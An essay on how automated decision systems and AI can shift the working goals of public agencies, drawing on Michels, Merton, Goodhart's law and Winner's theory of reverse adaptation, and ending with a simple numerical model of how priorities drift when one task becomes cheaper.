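# How deploying capable AI shifts the goals of the institutions meant to oversee it

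## Mandates, working goals and how to tell that a goal has shifted

Public agencies use automated systems to help decide who qualifies for a benefit, whose tax return to examine and which claims look fraudulent. Goal shift is a lasting change in what such an agency is for, or in what it rewards and defends in practice, rather than in how it pursues the same goal. Sociologists described such changes in political parties and government offices long before computers. The spread of automated decision systems, and more recently of AI, has given the subject a new form because the agencies that run these systems are often also responsible for overseeing them.

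Michigan automated its search for unemployment benefit fraud with a system called MiDAS, which falsely accused tens of thousands of claimants. According to *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026), switching the system on took one administrative decision, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

Cases like this raise the suspicion that after an agency automates one kind of check, that check becomes, within a few years, what the agency reports, funds and defends. False accusations and a slow reversal do not confirm this, because one would also expect them from an agency that kept the same goal throughout and bought a bad tool. To distinguish a changed goal from a bad tool, one needs to compare what the agency told legislators it was achieving, what it requested money to do and what it defended in court before and after it adopted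 the system. The general question is whether an institution's purpose moves over time toward whatever its automated systems do easily. In 1977 the political theorist Langdon Winner called this kind of adjustment of human ends to the available means "reverse adaptation".

### Who sets the goal and who carries it out

A principal is the person or body that an official or system acts for, and whose intentions they ought to carry out. In government, principals form a chain. Voters elect a legislature, which passes and funds an unemployment insurance act. An agency turns the act into procedures and buys software to sort the claims. Each link is the principal of the next, so the voters' intentions reach the software only after the legislature and the agency have interpreted them.

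An overseer is an institution that directs, checks or answers for an automated system. Courts, auditors and legislative committees are obvious examples, but the agency that runs the system is an overseer too, since it has to answer for the results. Dedyaev, following earlier researchers, observes that the state governs through algorithms and must also govern the algorithms. The agency relies on the software's flags to get through its caseload, and it is also best placed to notice when those flags are wrong. If it finds a fault in the software, it may lose the tool that clears its backlog, whereas an outside auditor who finds the same fault loses nothing.

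Real chains also branch. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe the English health service of the early 2000s, where about 600 organisations answered to the Department of Health, a monitoring unit working for the Prime Minister, the Treasury, a health care regulator and two national audit bodies. They cite another scholar who found nearly twenty more inspectors and assessors. With that many overseers, there may be no single answer to what a hospital's principals want.

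An institution's mandate is the purpose given to it by law or by those it answers to. Its working goal is what it rewards, funds, counts and defends in practice. The two rarely match exactly. A benefits office may have a mandate to pay everyone who qualifies and refuse everyone who does not, but promote its managers mainly for the overpayments they recover. A change in the mandate usually leaves a written record, such as an amended statute, but a working goal can shift a long way while the statute stays the same, which makes the shift harder to see and easier to deny. A shift in the working goal also differs from function creep, in which a system gradually takes on jobs outside its original remit. Dedyaev points out that a welfare system can keep the same overall role, which included both assistance and policing from the start, while the balance between them changes.

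*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, whereas most writing on loss of control over AI concerns machines that escape human constraint. The paper separates the entity that sets goals from the system it deploys to reach them, though the two can overlap, and it arranges goals in a hierarchy in which lower ones serve higher ones. An entity must also be able to re-set its goals, and it can lose control by becoming unable to change them or by replacing productive goals with unproductive ones. On this definition, an agency whose software follows every instruction perfectly could still lose control because its officials can no longer bring themselves to instruct it differently. Institutions routinely replace lower-level goals, and should. The worrying case is when people keep pursuing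 a lower-level goal, such as flagging suspicious claims, after it has stopped serving the higher one.

### Goal displacement before computers

Robert Michels's 1911 study of political parties dealt mainly with the German Social Democratic Party, then the largest socialist party in the world, which professed revolution and internal democracy and in his view practised neither. *Oligarchy*, an extract from that study, begins with associations small enough for members to control their delegates closely. The early leagues of Italian farm workers let a representative negotiate over wages only with a written authority signed by every member. In many early English trade unions, members took turns as delegate or drew lots. This stopped working once the job required legal knowledge, public speaking and a great deal of time. Members handed it to salaried officials and relied on summary reports, and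 although no one had changed the rules, their control over those officials became, in Michels's words, "purely fictitious".

That explains how principals lose control, but not why the goal changes. Drochon's *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* (2020) reconstructs Michels's explanation. Officials who earn their living from the party come to put its survival ahead of anything its members ask for, and so the party, once a means, "gradually becomes an end-in-itself". Michels believed that the officials meant well but that the logic of organisation bent their intentions, a process that later scholars called goal displacement. His example was the First World War, which he thought Europe's socialist parties failed to oppose because they depended on the national state for their existence.

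Drochon reports evidence that the rank and file wanted better living conditions, which is roughly what their leaders pursued. This is a serious objection to Michels's account, which assumed that the workers wanted revolution and that their leaders let them down. If Drochon is right, the party's officials had moved away from its official programme and toward its members, and the supposed displacement was at least partly the members getting what they wanted. Anyone who claims that an institution has abandoned its purpose therefore needs to show whose purpose it was.

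The sociologist Robert Merton described a similar process, but explained it differently, in a 1940 essay called "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality". In the version revised for *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton (1957) argued that a bureaucracy works only if its officials behave reliably, so it instils in them a strong attachment to the rules. It deliberately makes this attachment stronger than the work requires, as an engineer builds a bridge to carry more than the expected load. Over time officials transfer their loyalty from the purpose of the rules to the rules themselves, and apply them even in cases the drafters never imagined. Merton's mechanism does not depend on self-interest. He granted that officials protect their positions, but he thought pride in their craft was perhaps the more important reason they resist change.

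Merton's best-known illustration is the case of Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot on Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone on an American ship, with an American expedition, to a base on land that Americans claimed. The naturalization bureau explained that treating the base as American soil would have meant ruling on an international question outside its authority. The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because an outsider can't easily tell whether this was ritualism or an office keeping sensibly within its mandate. Merton supported his argument with illustrations but did not measure how often displacement occurs.

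### When the measure stands in for the purpose

Michels described how an organisation can turn from a means into an end, and Merton described the same change in a rule. It can also happen to a number used as a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing that matters, as a school might use exam results in place of learning. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated the standard warning about proxies in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, some years before the British government's money supply targets failed to control inflation in the 1980s. Goodhart's law is that a pattern in the data tends to break down once someone uses it for control, because people change their conduct when they know the data will be used to control them. Bevan and Hood apply the law to public services. For example, a short waiting list is a fair sign of a well-run hospital so long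 as nobody has a reason to shorten it by means other than running the hospital well.

From 2001 the Department of Health published a star rating for every health care organisation in England, based on about fifty kinds of targets, and managers with poor scores risked dismissal. One major hospital met its target for the waiting time of new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count toward the target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years. Bevan and Hood, who take the case from a parliamentary committee, think that number is probably an underestimate.

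The targets also had successes. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3 per cent did. The National Audit Office found that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied. But in 2004/05, 96 per cent of patients were seen within four hours according to official figures, while only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said they had been. Since nobody audited the figures systematically, Bevan and Hood conclude that no one knows how much of the improvement was genuine.

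A hospital that games a target frustrates its overseers without necessarily changing their goals. Ministers presumably still wanted patients to keep their sight. But overseers' goals could shift if they come to depend on the same numbers as the people they supervise. In the Soviet Union, Bevan and Hood note, the officials who supervised factories were interested in the same output figures as the factory managers, so they tolerated the gaming and sometimes encouraged it. They add that a suspicious observer might explain the missing audits in England the same way, since a government that has announced falling waiting times has little reason to look for evidence against them. They do not claim to have proved this, but it describes how a proxy could become an overseer's working goal, as the overseer starts to need the number for its own purposes and stops wanting to know whether it is true.

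### Three tests for a goal shift

A critic can redescribe almost any bad result of automation as a change of purpose. Three tests make that harder.

The documentation test requires evidence of the goal from before and after the change. For a mandate, that means statutes and official directions. For a working goal, it means budget requests, performance reports, promotion criteria and the positions officials took when challenged. Dedyaev provides a workable model by reconstructing each welfare system at two or three points in time, starting with its configuration at launch. Launch is a little late for this question because the agency has already decided what to automate, so records from before the purchase would be better. Welfare offices also combined help with policing long before they had algorithms, so an office that polices claimants today may be doing what it always did.

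To pass the attribution test, a change must have followed from what the technology could do, rather than from politics or money. The change in English hospitals fails this test. At the end of March 2003, almost no patient in England was recorded as waiting more than twelve months for a planned admission, compared with 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. Bevan and Hood treat those countries as a natural experiment because they had similar public health services but no star ratings. England differed because of a political decision to reward and punish managers based on the numbers, which is hard to attribute to a new ability to count. Michels's party may also fail the test, because its members may have wanted the new goal all along.

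In most real cases, politics and technology will both contribute to the shift. A minister who wants to look tough on fraud is more likely to act when someone is selling a cheap fraud detector. The scope of the new goal, as well as its timing, helps separate the two causes. Suppose politicians demand less fraud of every kind, but the agency ends up pursuing only the kind its software can find. Politics then explains why the agency turned to fraud, while the software is the better explanation for its narrower focus.

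The persistence test is whether a goal survives when the means change or fail. If an agency loses its software and goes back to its old priorities, its goal probably never moved. If its officials look for another way to run the same check, and defend the check as the agency's proper business, the goal has outlasted the tool that led to it. Dedyaev reports that even after the settlement, Michigan's system did not return to a configuration oriented toward supporting claimants. That could be persistence, but he also gives a plainer explanation, that each year on an existing path makes it easier to stay and harder to leave. An agency can be stuck with a system that nobody there values, so persistence counts most where officials had a real chance to drop the goal and chose to keep it.

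Reallocation, which means doing more of a task because it has become cheaper while valuing each task as before, passes none of these tests. For example, an office that acquires software for comparing claims with payroll records might run many more comparisons and make fewer home visits. Its documents would show new activity under the old goal, though someone who saw only the activity figures might well report a change of purpose. If a legislator asked how much a missed home visit mattered, the office would give the same answer as before. The software would have caused the extra comparisons but no change of goal. If payroll data became expensive again, the staff would go back to visiting. In practice, automated checks seldom become expensive again, so reallocation and goal shift can look alike for years. Cases in which a system broke down or a court stopped it are therefore more informative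 than cases in which it kept running.

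## Winner's theory of reverse adaptation

Langdon Winner's theory of reverse adaptation concerns offices that come to want a procedure, such as a payroll check, for its own sake. An office that runs more checks because they have become cheaper may still have the same goals as before. Winner set out the theory in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), a book about the fear, common in modern political thought, that technology has slipped out of human control. He built it largely from the work of earlier writers, above all the French social theorist Jacques Ellul, and extended their arguments where he thought they needed it.

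### The straight-line picture of tool use

Winner thinks tool use rarely follows the sequence most people picture, in which someone starts with an end in mind, compares the instruments that might achieve it, uses one of them in the normal way, and judges the results by the original end. This is because hardly anyone in a large technical system takes part in every step, and most people only receive the product. Someone who switches on a lamp had no say in what the electricity network is for or how it works, so Winner calls this "utilization" rather than use.

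Winner defines reverse adaptation as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character ...". He looked for it first among people who work inside technical systems. Their jobs require speed, accuracy and high output for the effort spent, which are sensible standards for an assembly line. In time they apply the same standards to activities that have other purposes. One of his examples is the fashion for speed-reading courses, which promised more words per minute. It is hard to apply that standard to the kind of reading Nietzsche recommended, in which readers go for a walk and ponder what they found in a book.

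Winner insists that people go on wanting, deciding and acting at every stage. He compares the situation to a car that still has a driver, although the relation between driver and car is not always what one would expect. An agency therefore cannot refute the theory by pointing out that a human official approves every decision, because the official may have full command of the software and still have come to see its output as the purpose of the job.

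### How general ends become instrument-specific

Ellul had argued that a society's large ends, such as happiness, liberty and justice, become vague just as its techniques become very effective. People assume that everybody knows what the ends are, so they stop arguing about them and work on finding better means. They still need a standard for choosing between means, and they use efficiency. Ellul concluded that this leaves no real choice, because people switch methods only after finding the old one less efficient, and a machine could make the same comparison.

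Winner then argues that once people have stopped discussing a general end, the available technique defines it, and the end becomes "instrument-specific". The desire to move about becomes the desire to own a car, the need to communicate becomes a need for telephone service, and the need to eat becomes a need for a refrigerator, a stove and a convenient supermarket. Each of these instruments works only as part of a network, so anyone who wants the instrument acquires a stake in the rest of the network. Winner remarks that each time he switches on his electric typewriter, he votes for everything the power company Consolidated Edison has connected.

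An economist might reply that the ends have not changed here. In a country full of roads, a person can want a car purely because it is a good way of getting around. The difference between wanting a car as a means and wanting it for itself shows only when the car stops serving its purpose. Commuters stuck in traffic who would gladly take a train wanted the car only to get to work, but if they will consider nothing except wider roads, the car has arguably become part of what they want. Winner does not separate these cases, and his examples would fit either.

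Techniques for measuring performance can change ends too. Each registers some factors and blocks out others, and people have to fit themselves to it if they want a result. Winner's example is the computer-scored entrance examination for American colleges, which could record only what a student could express by pencilling in squares during a four-hour sitting. Students and teachers soon learned what counted, and it was not unusual for pupils in their last year of high school to spend most of their time practising for the exam. Because multiple-choice questions did not test writing, people had begun to worry that basic writing skills were deteriorating. An official of the testing organisation said teachers were warning that schools would not value writing if the College Board did not require it.

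This goes further than the gaming that Bevan and Hood described, since a manager can manipulate a waiting list and still care about the patients. The teachers in Winner's example expected schools to stop valuing writing, which would change the schools' working goal. The evidence for such a change is thin. It consists of a widespread worry and one official's account of what teachers predicted, with no comparison of what schools taught before and after the tests arrived.

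### Five patterns in large systems

Winner thought the same reversal could happen to a whole organisation. In his account, a large technical system depends on suppliers, customers, other systems and the law. Its managers have to plan, because a failure in one part spreads to the others, and they cannot plan around things they do not control. The system's own purpose may also get in their way, either because it rules out further growth or because it comes from a legislature that can change it. The managers then have a motive to control the purpose, as they would an uncertain supply, and to shape it to suit the system.

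Winner often writes of systems that decide or seek things, and explains that he is describing the behaviour of the whole system, including the people in it. This shorthand is convenient, but it doesn't identify the particular managers and officials who write budget requests or lobby legislators, which is the step that matters most for the attribution test.

Winner lists five patterns of this behaviour. Two of them, control over markets and the shaping of consumers' needs, mainly describe firms. On markets, he relies on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who found that large companies such as General Motors and U.S. Steel escape market pressure by buying their suppliers or outlets, using their size to dictate prices, and signing long contracts, the most secure of which are with the state. A benefits agency has no market to control in this sense, but it may well be the customer in one of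 those contracts.

Firms shape needs through advertising, product design and promotion, so that people come to want what the firms can best produce. Winner refuses to call these needs false. A person who says he must have an automatic garage door opener really wants one, but in Winner's view the want is not autonomous, because a large system depended on his wanting it. Winner accepts the objection that human needs have always depended on what a society could make, but replies that no earlier period stimulated needs so deliberately. A public-sector counterpart is hard to find, because claimants rarely come to want fraud investigations.

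The other three patterns fit public agencies at least as well as they fit firms. One is influence over the political bodies that are supposed to regulate them. Winner mentions railroads, oil companies, drug producers and public utilities, whose regulators often came under their influence. He thinks the best examples are public bodies, such as the Army Corps of Engineers, that can in effect write their own instructions. An agency can do this without corrupting anyone, because it usually knows more about its own operations than the legislature does, and legislators ask it what is feasible.

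Reverse adaptation can also take the form of a search for a mission to match existing capabilities. After NASA had flown men to the Moon, it needed new reasons to keep its organisation together. Winner listed proposals for the space shuttle, aircraft that could take off from very short runways, expeditions to Mars, Venus and Jupiter, and colonies on asteroids. He thought they all rested on the same argument, that the country should not let such a team fall apart. He saw similar reasoning in military aviation, where the nation might not need a new bomber, but the manufacturers needed the contract, and cities such as Seattle and Los Angeles needed the manufacturers. He hypothesised that if people consider a system important, and it needs a new purpose to survive, they will support that purpose whatever its value.

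NASA is not a clear case of reverse adaptation. Congress founded the agency in 1958 for aeronautics and space exploration in general, three years before President Kennedy gave it the goal of landing people on the Moon, so an expedition to Mars was already within its mandate. Its working goal may have shifted if managers began choosing projects to keep staff and equipment busy, but Winner's list of proposals cannot show that they did.

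The last pattern is the discovery of a crisis, either a threat or a shortage, that justifies expansion. Winner claims that whenever Congress lost interest in new weapons, the Department of Defense could produce intelligence showing a "gap" in precisely that area. He treats the 1970s shortages of natural gas, petroleum and electricity similarly. He argues that the organisation asking for money often has a near monopoly on the relevant information and can publish it selectively, while outsiders don't know enough to ask what kind of shortage it is or what else might relieve it. He does not accuse anyone of lying, and he allows that a shortage may be real. Power companies combined two patterns by advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis. An agency that both hunts for fraud and estimates how much fraud exists is in a comparable position, whether or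 not it takes advantage of it.

Much of this could happen without advanced technology. Michels's party officials also put their organisation's survival first, and a survival motive is enough to explain why NASA looked for new work, but not why the proposals all called for spacecraft or aircraft. Winner adds to Michels the idea that the new goal matches what the organisation can already do. This match doesn't depend on machines either, since an office of lawyers would presumably look for legal work.

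Winner did not think the patterns were universal, since the ordinary sequence from ends to means sometimes holds and the two sometimes mix. He did not consider reverse adaptation inherently wrong, but he objected that people who expect technical systems to behave like tools will misunderstand what happens to them. As a test, he suggested working out how much of the US federal budget, or of consumers' yearly spending, reflects each process, but he said that doing so was not his purpose. He chose his examples because they fit the theory, so they cannot show how often the patterns occur.

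### Where Winner departs from Ellul

Winner takes most of his account of ends and means from Ellul, but they disagree about where power ends up. Ellul expected technology to centralise everything. Separate electricity networks, for instance, waste money and cause practical difficulties, so engineers connect them. The same pressure operates between industries, and only the state can coordinate the result. Ellul therefore predicted a state that controls all technical activity, with a small elite of planners at its centre.

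Social scientists had already gathered evidence against this picture, finding, for example, that units within an organisation use their own information to pursue their own aims and frustrate control from the centre. Winner gave this evidence little weight, since most influential organisations were still hierarchies and tried to stay that way. His disagreement with Ellul rests instead on reverse adaptation itself. By the time several large systems can shape their own purposes, they are also strong enough to resist a central planner. He therefore expected power to spread among many separate systems, each making demands on the state.

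Winner's theory changes the meaning of technocracy, which usually refers to rule by technical experts. He uses the word for any public decision in which the upkeep of existing systems determines what people should want, even if the decision-makers have no technical training. A senator who votes for an unnecessary aircraft to protect jobs is acting technocratically in this sense. If Winner is right, a government could replace every engineer in an agency with a generalist and the agency's goals would still drift in the same way. Nobody could observe this drift from a single place, because each agency would drift toward whatever its own systems do well.

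### Is the theory technological determinism?

An obvious complaint is that Winner has revived technological determinism. He defines the strongest form of this doctrine as the view that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition of all its social patterns and that technological change is the most important source of social change. Critics answer that nobody can isolate one cause, since climate, religion, markets and politics all affect both a society and its technology. They also object on moral grounds that people choose which devices to adopt, and that a new device, in a phrase Winner quotes, "merely opens a door".

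Winner concedes that no one can prove technology is the primary cause, and he denies that its outcomes are absolutely inevitable. But he thinks scholars too often make one of these points and then drop the subject. Railways, electrification and mass communications plainly shaped how people live, and saying that many factors were involved does not explain how they did so.

That is a reasonable reply, but Winner does not always stay within it. Later in the book he writes that whoever is in control, whatever their class or interests, "will be forced to take approximately the same steps" to maintain and expand technical systems, and he calls the pressures "perhaps even insurmountable". This is hard to distinguish from determinism, at least for societies that already depend on such systems. His main evidence is the Soviet Union. Lenin wanted workers to run the economy. He also wanted electrification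 and the methods of Frederick Taylor, an American engineer who broke work down into precisely timed motions, and he assumed these aims were compatible. Winner concluded in 1977 that the regime had done remarkably well by the ordinary standards of an industrial state but had failed completely at the distinctive aims of the revolution, such as abolishing classes and giving workers control. Changing who owned the factories had made surprisingly little difference to how people worked in them.

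The Soviet case cannot settle the matter, because the country's early history also included a civil war, an economic collapse and a dictatorship. Winner says it would be absurd to attribute the outcome to technology alone. The Bolsheviks also admired Taylor's methods and chose them when they might have chosen others. The case is therefore compatible with a weaker claim, that technology exerts strong pressure which other leaders could have resisted. This claim is more useful because it can be checked. If agencies with similar software but different political leaders drift in the same direction, technology probably contributes, whereas politics looks like the better explanation if they drift apart.

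### Do interested groups choose the technology?

A rival explanation starts with people who already know what they want and choose the technology that will get it for them. Marxists made this kind of argument about society as a whole, and Winner anticipated in 1977 that they would see reverse adaptation as only a sign of a ruling class presenting its own interests as technical necessities. He answered that his theory supplements explanations based on class or interest groups, because neither accounts for how people's motives, whatever they are at first, get deflected when people turn to technology to solve their problems.

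A few years later, sociologists developed the rival view in more detail. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) is one of the original statements of social constructivism about technology, which traces an artefact's design to the "relevant social groups" that have a stake in it. Winner had already conceded part of the case in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, an essay first published in *Daedalus* in 1980. In it he describes attention to social forces as a needed corrective to naive determinism, but warns that anyone who takes the corrective literally will conclude that technical things do not matter at all. He calls his theory a necessary complement to social explanations rather than a replacement for them.

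In one of the essay's examples, Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 in the mid-1880s on moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost than the skilled workers had, and the company abandoned them after three years. By then McCormick had used them to break the moulders' union, which was why he had bought them. He had this goal before he bought the machines and using them did not change it, so he only chose a technology that served an interest he already had.

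The mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s onward, is a more complicated case. It shook the fruit so roughly that the researchers bred tougher tomatoes, which tasted worse. Each machine cost more than $50,000 and was economical only on very large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although total output rose, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two scholars who studied the controversy concluded that the developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner does not apply the term reverse adaptation to this case, but it is close to a literal example, since the breeders changed what counted as a good tomato to suit the machine. Large growers' interests still mattered, because agricultural research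 at public universities had favoured them for decades.

Winner also argues that people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, and lose most of it once they have invested money and formed habits around it. This helps reconcile the two approaches, because the influence of interest groups should explain an agency's purchase of a system better than it explains what the agency wants from the system ten years later. Researchers who look only at the purchase will tend to find that politics explains the agency's choices, while those who start after the system is running will tend to find that technology does.

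Winner was less conciliatory in his later reply to the constructivists, the 1993 article *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. According to AcaWiki's summary, he credited them with bringing empirical rigour to the field but thought they had almost lost sight of how a technology affects people after someone has chosen it. A study of the "relevant" groups also leaves out groups that had no voice in the design but have to live with the result. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later critique of the constructivist model, takes up this point and adds that the model implicitly treats the groups as equal and assumes that all of them were present during the design. In a welfare agency, the missing group would usually be the claimants.

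Winner went on to accuse the constructivists of moral and political indifference. Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, defended them against that charge, and Feenberg, in *Critical Constructivism*, later tried to combine close studies of particular designs with a general criticism of technological society. This part of the dispute is about what scholars ought to care about and has little bearing on whether goals shift. On that question, Winner's complement still needs evidence about who decided what and when, which the constructivists were good at providing.

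### Uses of the theory for AI

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies Winner's definition to people who delegate tasks to AI systems. It challenges the common assumption that humans and AI naturally benefit each other. Hila notes that users did not design these systems and have to fit their ends to what the systems offer, and that companies can build chatbots to encourage emotional dependence. Hila also argues that when many people delegate to AI, each for sensible reasons, they can lock one another into lower shared standards of checking. Winner explained lock-in mainly by the size and interdependence of physical systems, so Hila's argument adds a way for lock-in to arise among separate users of a chatbot. Hila accepts that people can also use AI to pursue their own goals more effectively.

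But Hila combines Winner's idea with another one that goes by the same name. The philosopher Andy Clark used "reverse adaptation" for environments that exploit human behaviour for someone else's ends, and Hila follows the philosopher Joseph Heath in applying this to advertising, junk food and social media. Winner's process does not require anyone to gain from it, as exploitation does. An agency could drift toward what its software does well even if the vendor had gone out of business. Evidence that a vendor encouraged the drift therefore supports a commercial cause and should not be counted as evidence for the technological cause Winner described.

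The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk became the public face of in 2025, raises the opposite difficulty. It pushed the American federal administration to automate quickly in the name of efficiency, the standard that Ellul expected to displace all others. But the push came from identifiable people outside the agencies, who treated their technical expertise as a source of political authority. That looks more like rule by a technical elite, which Winner thought was the wrong way to understand technocracy, than like pressure from systems already in place. His theory would apply if later officials who never shared DOGE's aims came to define their agencies' work by what the automated systems can do.

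## How a cheaper task can become the goal: a worked model

A small model can show when a cheaper task changes an agency's goals and when it changes only the agency's workload, which Winner's examples of reverse adaptation do not. The model is invented, uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and does not estimate anything about a real agency.

### An agency with two tasks

Suppose a benefits agency has a yearly budget, B, of 100 and two ways of checking claims. Task 1 is comparing a claim with payroll records, at a cost of c1 per case, and task 2 is visiting the claimant at home, at a cost of c2. The agency's managers give task 1 a weight w, between 0 and 1, and give task 2 the rest, 1 − w. They then choose the numbers of cases, x1 and x2, that make the following sum as large as the budget allows:

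w ln(x1) + (1 − w) ln(x2)

The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra case worth less than the one before, and going from 5 visits to 10 adds as much value as going from 50 to 100. The managers do best when the last pound spent on each task adds the same value, because otherwise they could gain by moving money from one to the other. This happens when they spend a fraction w of the budget on task 1 and the rest on task 2. The agency therefore handles x1 = wB/c1 payroll comparisons and x2 = (1 − w)B/c2 home visits.

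If w is 0.5 and both costs are 10, the agency handles five comparisons and five visits. If automation then cuts c1 to 1, it handles 50 comparisons and still makes five visits. Through this reallocation, comparisons rise from half of all cases to 91 per cent, but the weights do not change and the agency still spends 50 on each task.

Reallocation is also the explanation to try first. Stigler and Becker argued in *De Gustibus* (1977) that stable preferences can explain many kinds of behaviour that people usually attribute to changing tastes.

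### When output feeds back into priorities

Now suppose the managers learn their priorities partly from what the agency does. This is plausible, since new staff learn what the job is by watching colleagues, and legislators know the agency mainly through the figures it reports. Let s be task 1's share of all cases. Each year the managers keep four-fifths of the old weight and take the remaining fifth from the agency's output:

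next w = 0.8w + 0.2s

In the first year s is 50/55, or 0.91, so the next weight is 0.58. The managers now spend 58 on comparisons, which raises the share of comparisons to 0.93 and the next weight to 0.65. The year after that the weight is 0.71, and it keeps rising toward 1. After ten years the agency makes less than one home visit a year. The original mandate doesn't change this outcome. If the agency had started with a weight of only 0.01 on comparisons, the weight would still approach 1, but later.

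Nobody in this story games a target or misreports a figure. Each year the managers do exactly what they now think best.

The weights drift because automation lowers one cost more than the other. The ratio of comparisons to visits equals the ratio of their weights multiplied by c2/c1, so if the costs are equal, s equals w and the rule leaves the weight unchanged. If automation had cut both costs to 1, the agency would handle 50 cases of each kind and its weights would stay at 0.5, even though it had become ten times as productive.

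There is reason to expect AI to cut the cost of some tasks more than others. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models firms as automating a task when the combined cost of measuring it and having an AI agent do it is less than a human wage, which favours easily measured tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when the evaluation nonprofit METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, although models were still improving quickly at coding. This evidence is about AI research rather than benefit claims, so it supports the general assumption of uneven costs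 but not any particular gap.

### A pull back toward the mandate

Real agencies have legislatures, courts and auditors that remind them of their original purpose. The model can include this as an anchor, which pulls the weight back toward the 0.5 in the mandate:

next w = 0.6w + 0.2s + 0.2(0.5)

| Year | Weight without anchor | Comparisons, visits | Weight with anchor | Comparisons, visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
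| 0 | 0.50 | 50, 5.0 | 0.50 | 50, 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 58, 4.2 | 0.58 | 58, 4.2 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 65, 3.5 | 0.64 | 64, 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 71, 2.9 | 0.67 | 67, 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 93, 0.7 | 0.73 | 73, 2.7 |

The anchor makes no difference in the first year because the weight still matches the mandate, leaving nothing to correct. The two agencies then diverge slowly, so an observer with two or three years of records could hardly tell which one had the anchor.

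The anchored weight settles near 0.73, halfway between s and 0.5. Because s can't exceed 1, the weight can't pass 0.75, however cheap comparisons become. A weaker anchor would raise this ceiling. If the anchor's share of the rule fell from 0.2 to 0.1, with the managers keeping 0.7 of the old weight, the ceiling would be 0.83. Even with the anchor's share at 0.2, the agency makes only about half as many visits as its mandate implies.

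### The doubtful assumptions

The most doubtful assumption is that the managers learn from the number of cases. A payroll comparison and a home visit each count as one case, although a visit may reveal far more. If the agency counted comparisons in batches of ten, its 50 comparisons would be five batches against five visits, s would be 0.5, and the weights would never change. The weights would also stay the same if the managers looked at spending instead of cases, because the share of spending on task 1 is always w. So the drift occurs only if the agency judges itself by a count that ignores the value of each case. Such a count is a proxy, like the waiting times in English hospitals.

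The learning rule also has an awkward implication for the time before computers. Telephone calls have long been cheaper than home visits, so an agency without an anchor should have drifted almost entirely to telephone calls decades ago. Since many agencies kept doing expensive work, either they learn much less from their output than the model assumes or they have had anchors all along. I would therefore not take the version without an anchor as a forecast. (Its use is to show which way the pull goes when nothing opposes it.)

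The assumption of a fixed budget is also doubtful, since governments often automate to save money. The size of the budget does not affect the weights, but it does affect what an observer sees. Suppose the legislature cuts the budget to 55, enough to pay for the original five cases of each kind at the new prices. An agency with its weights still at 0.5 would run 27.5 comparisons and make only 2.75 visits. Visits would fall by almost half without any change in what the managers value.

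Automation might also raise the cost of a visit above 10. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2025) shows that automating one task can raise the marginal cost of the others when employers know little about which tasks their workers prefer. If a visit came to cost 12.5, the agency would make four visits instead of five, with the same weights. A fall in visits is therefore poor evidence of a goal shift unless one also knows how the budget and costs changed.

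### What would reveal a changed weight

Because this model uses a logarithm, the share of spending on task 1 equals its weight, so an auditor could read the weight from the accounts. Naseer, Mehmood and colleagues (2025), in *The Policy Preferences of Senior Civil Servants*, gave nearly 1,000 senior Pakistani officials a hypothetical budget to divide between their two top priorities, and varied the relative price of the two. They found that 81.3 per cent treated the priorities as complements. When one priority became cheaper, these officials spent a smaller share on it, to keep the two at comparable levels. If the managers of a benefits agency think the same way, automation should reduce the share of money going to payroll comparisons, and even a constant share would suggest that the weight on those comparisons had risen. Officials may behave differently with a real budget, though.

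Managers who treat the tasks as close substitutes would do the opposite. In the formula that Naseer and colleagues use, with equal weights and a substitutability of 0.5 (where 0 is the logarithmic case and 1 means perfect substitutes), the agency would jump to about 91 comparisons and 0.9 visits as soon as comparisons became cheap. The drifting agency without an anchor reaches the same numbers after nine years. Nobody could tell the two agencies apart from a single year's accounts at that point, but the accounts from earlier years might show the difference, because the first agency changes its spending once and stops, while the other keeps changing it after costs have settled. Even that evidence would not be conclusive, since slow hiring and retraining could spread a single adjustment over several years.

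The persistence test works better here. Suppose comparisons go back to costing 10 after three years. An agency that had only reallocated would return to five cases of each kind. One that had drifted without an anchor would run 7.1 comparisons and make 2.9 visits, and it would stay there, because equal costs stop the drift but don't reverse it. With an anchor, its weight would gradually return to 0.5.

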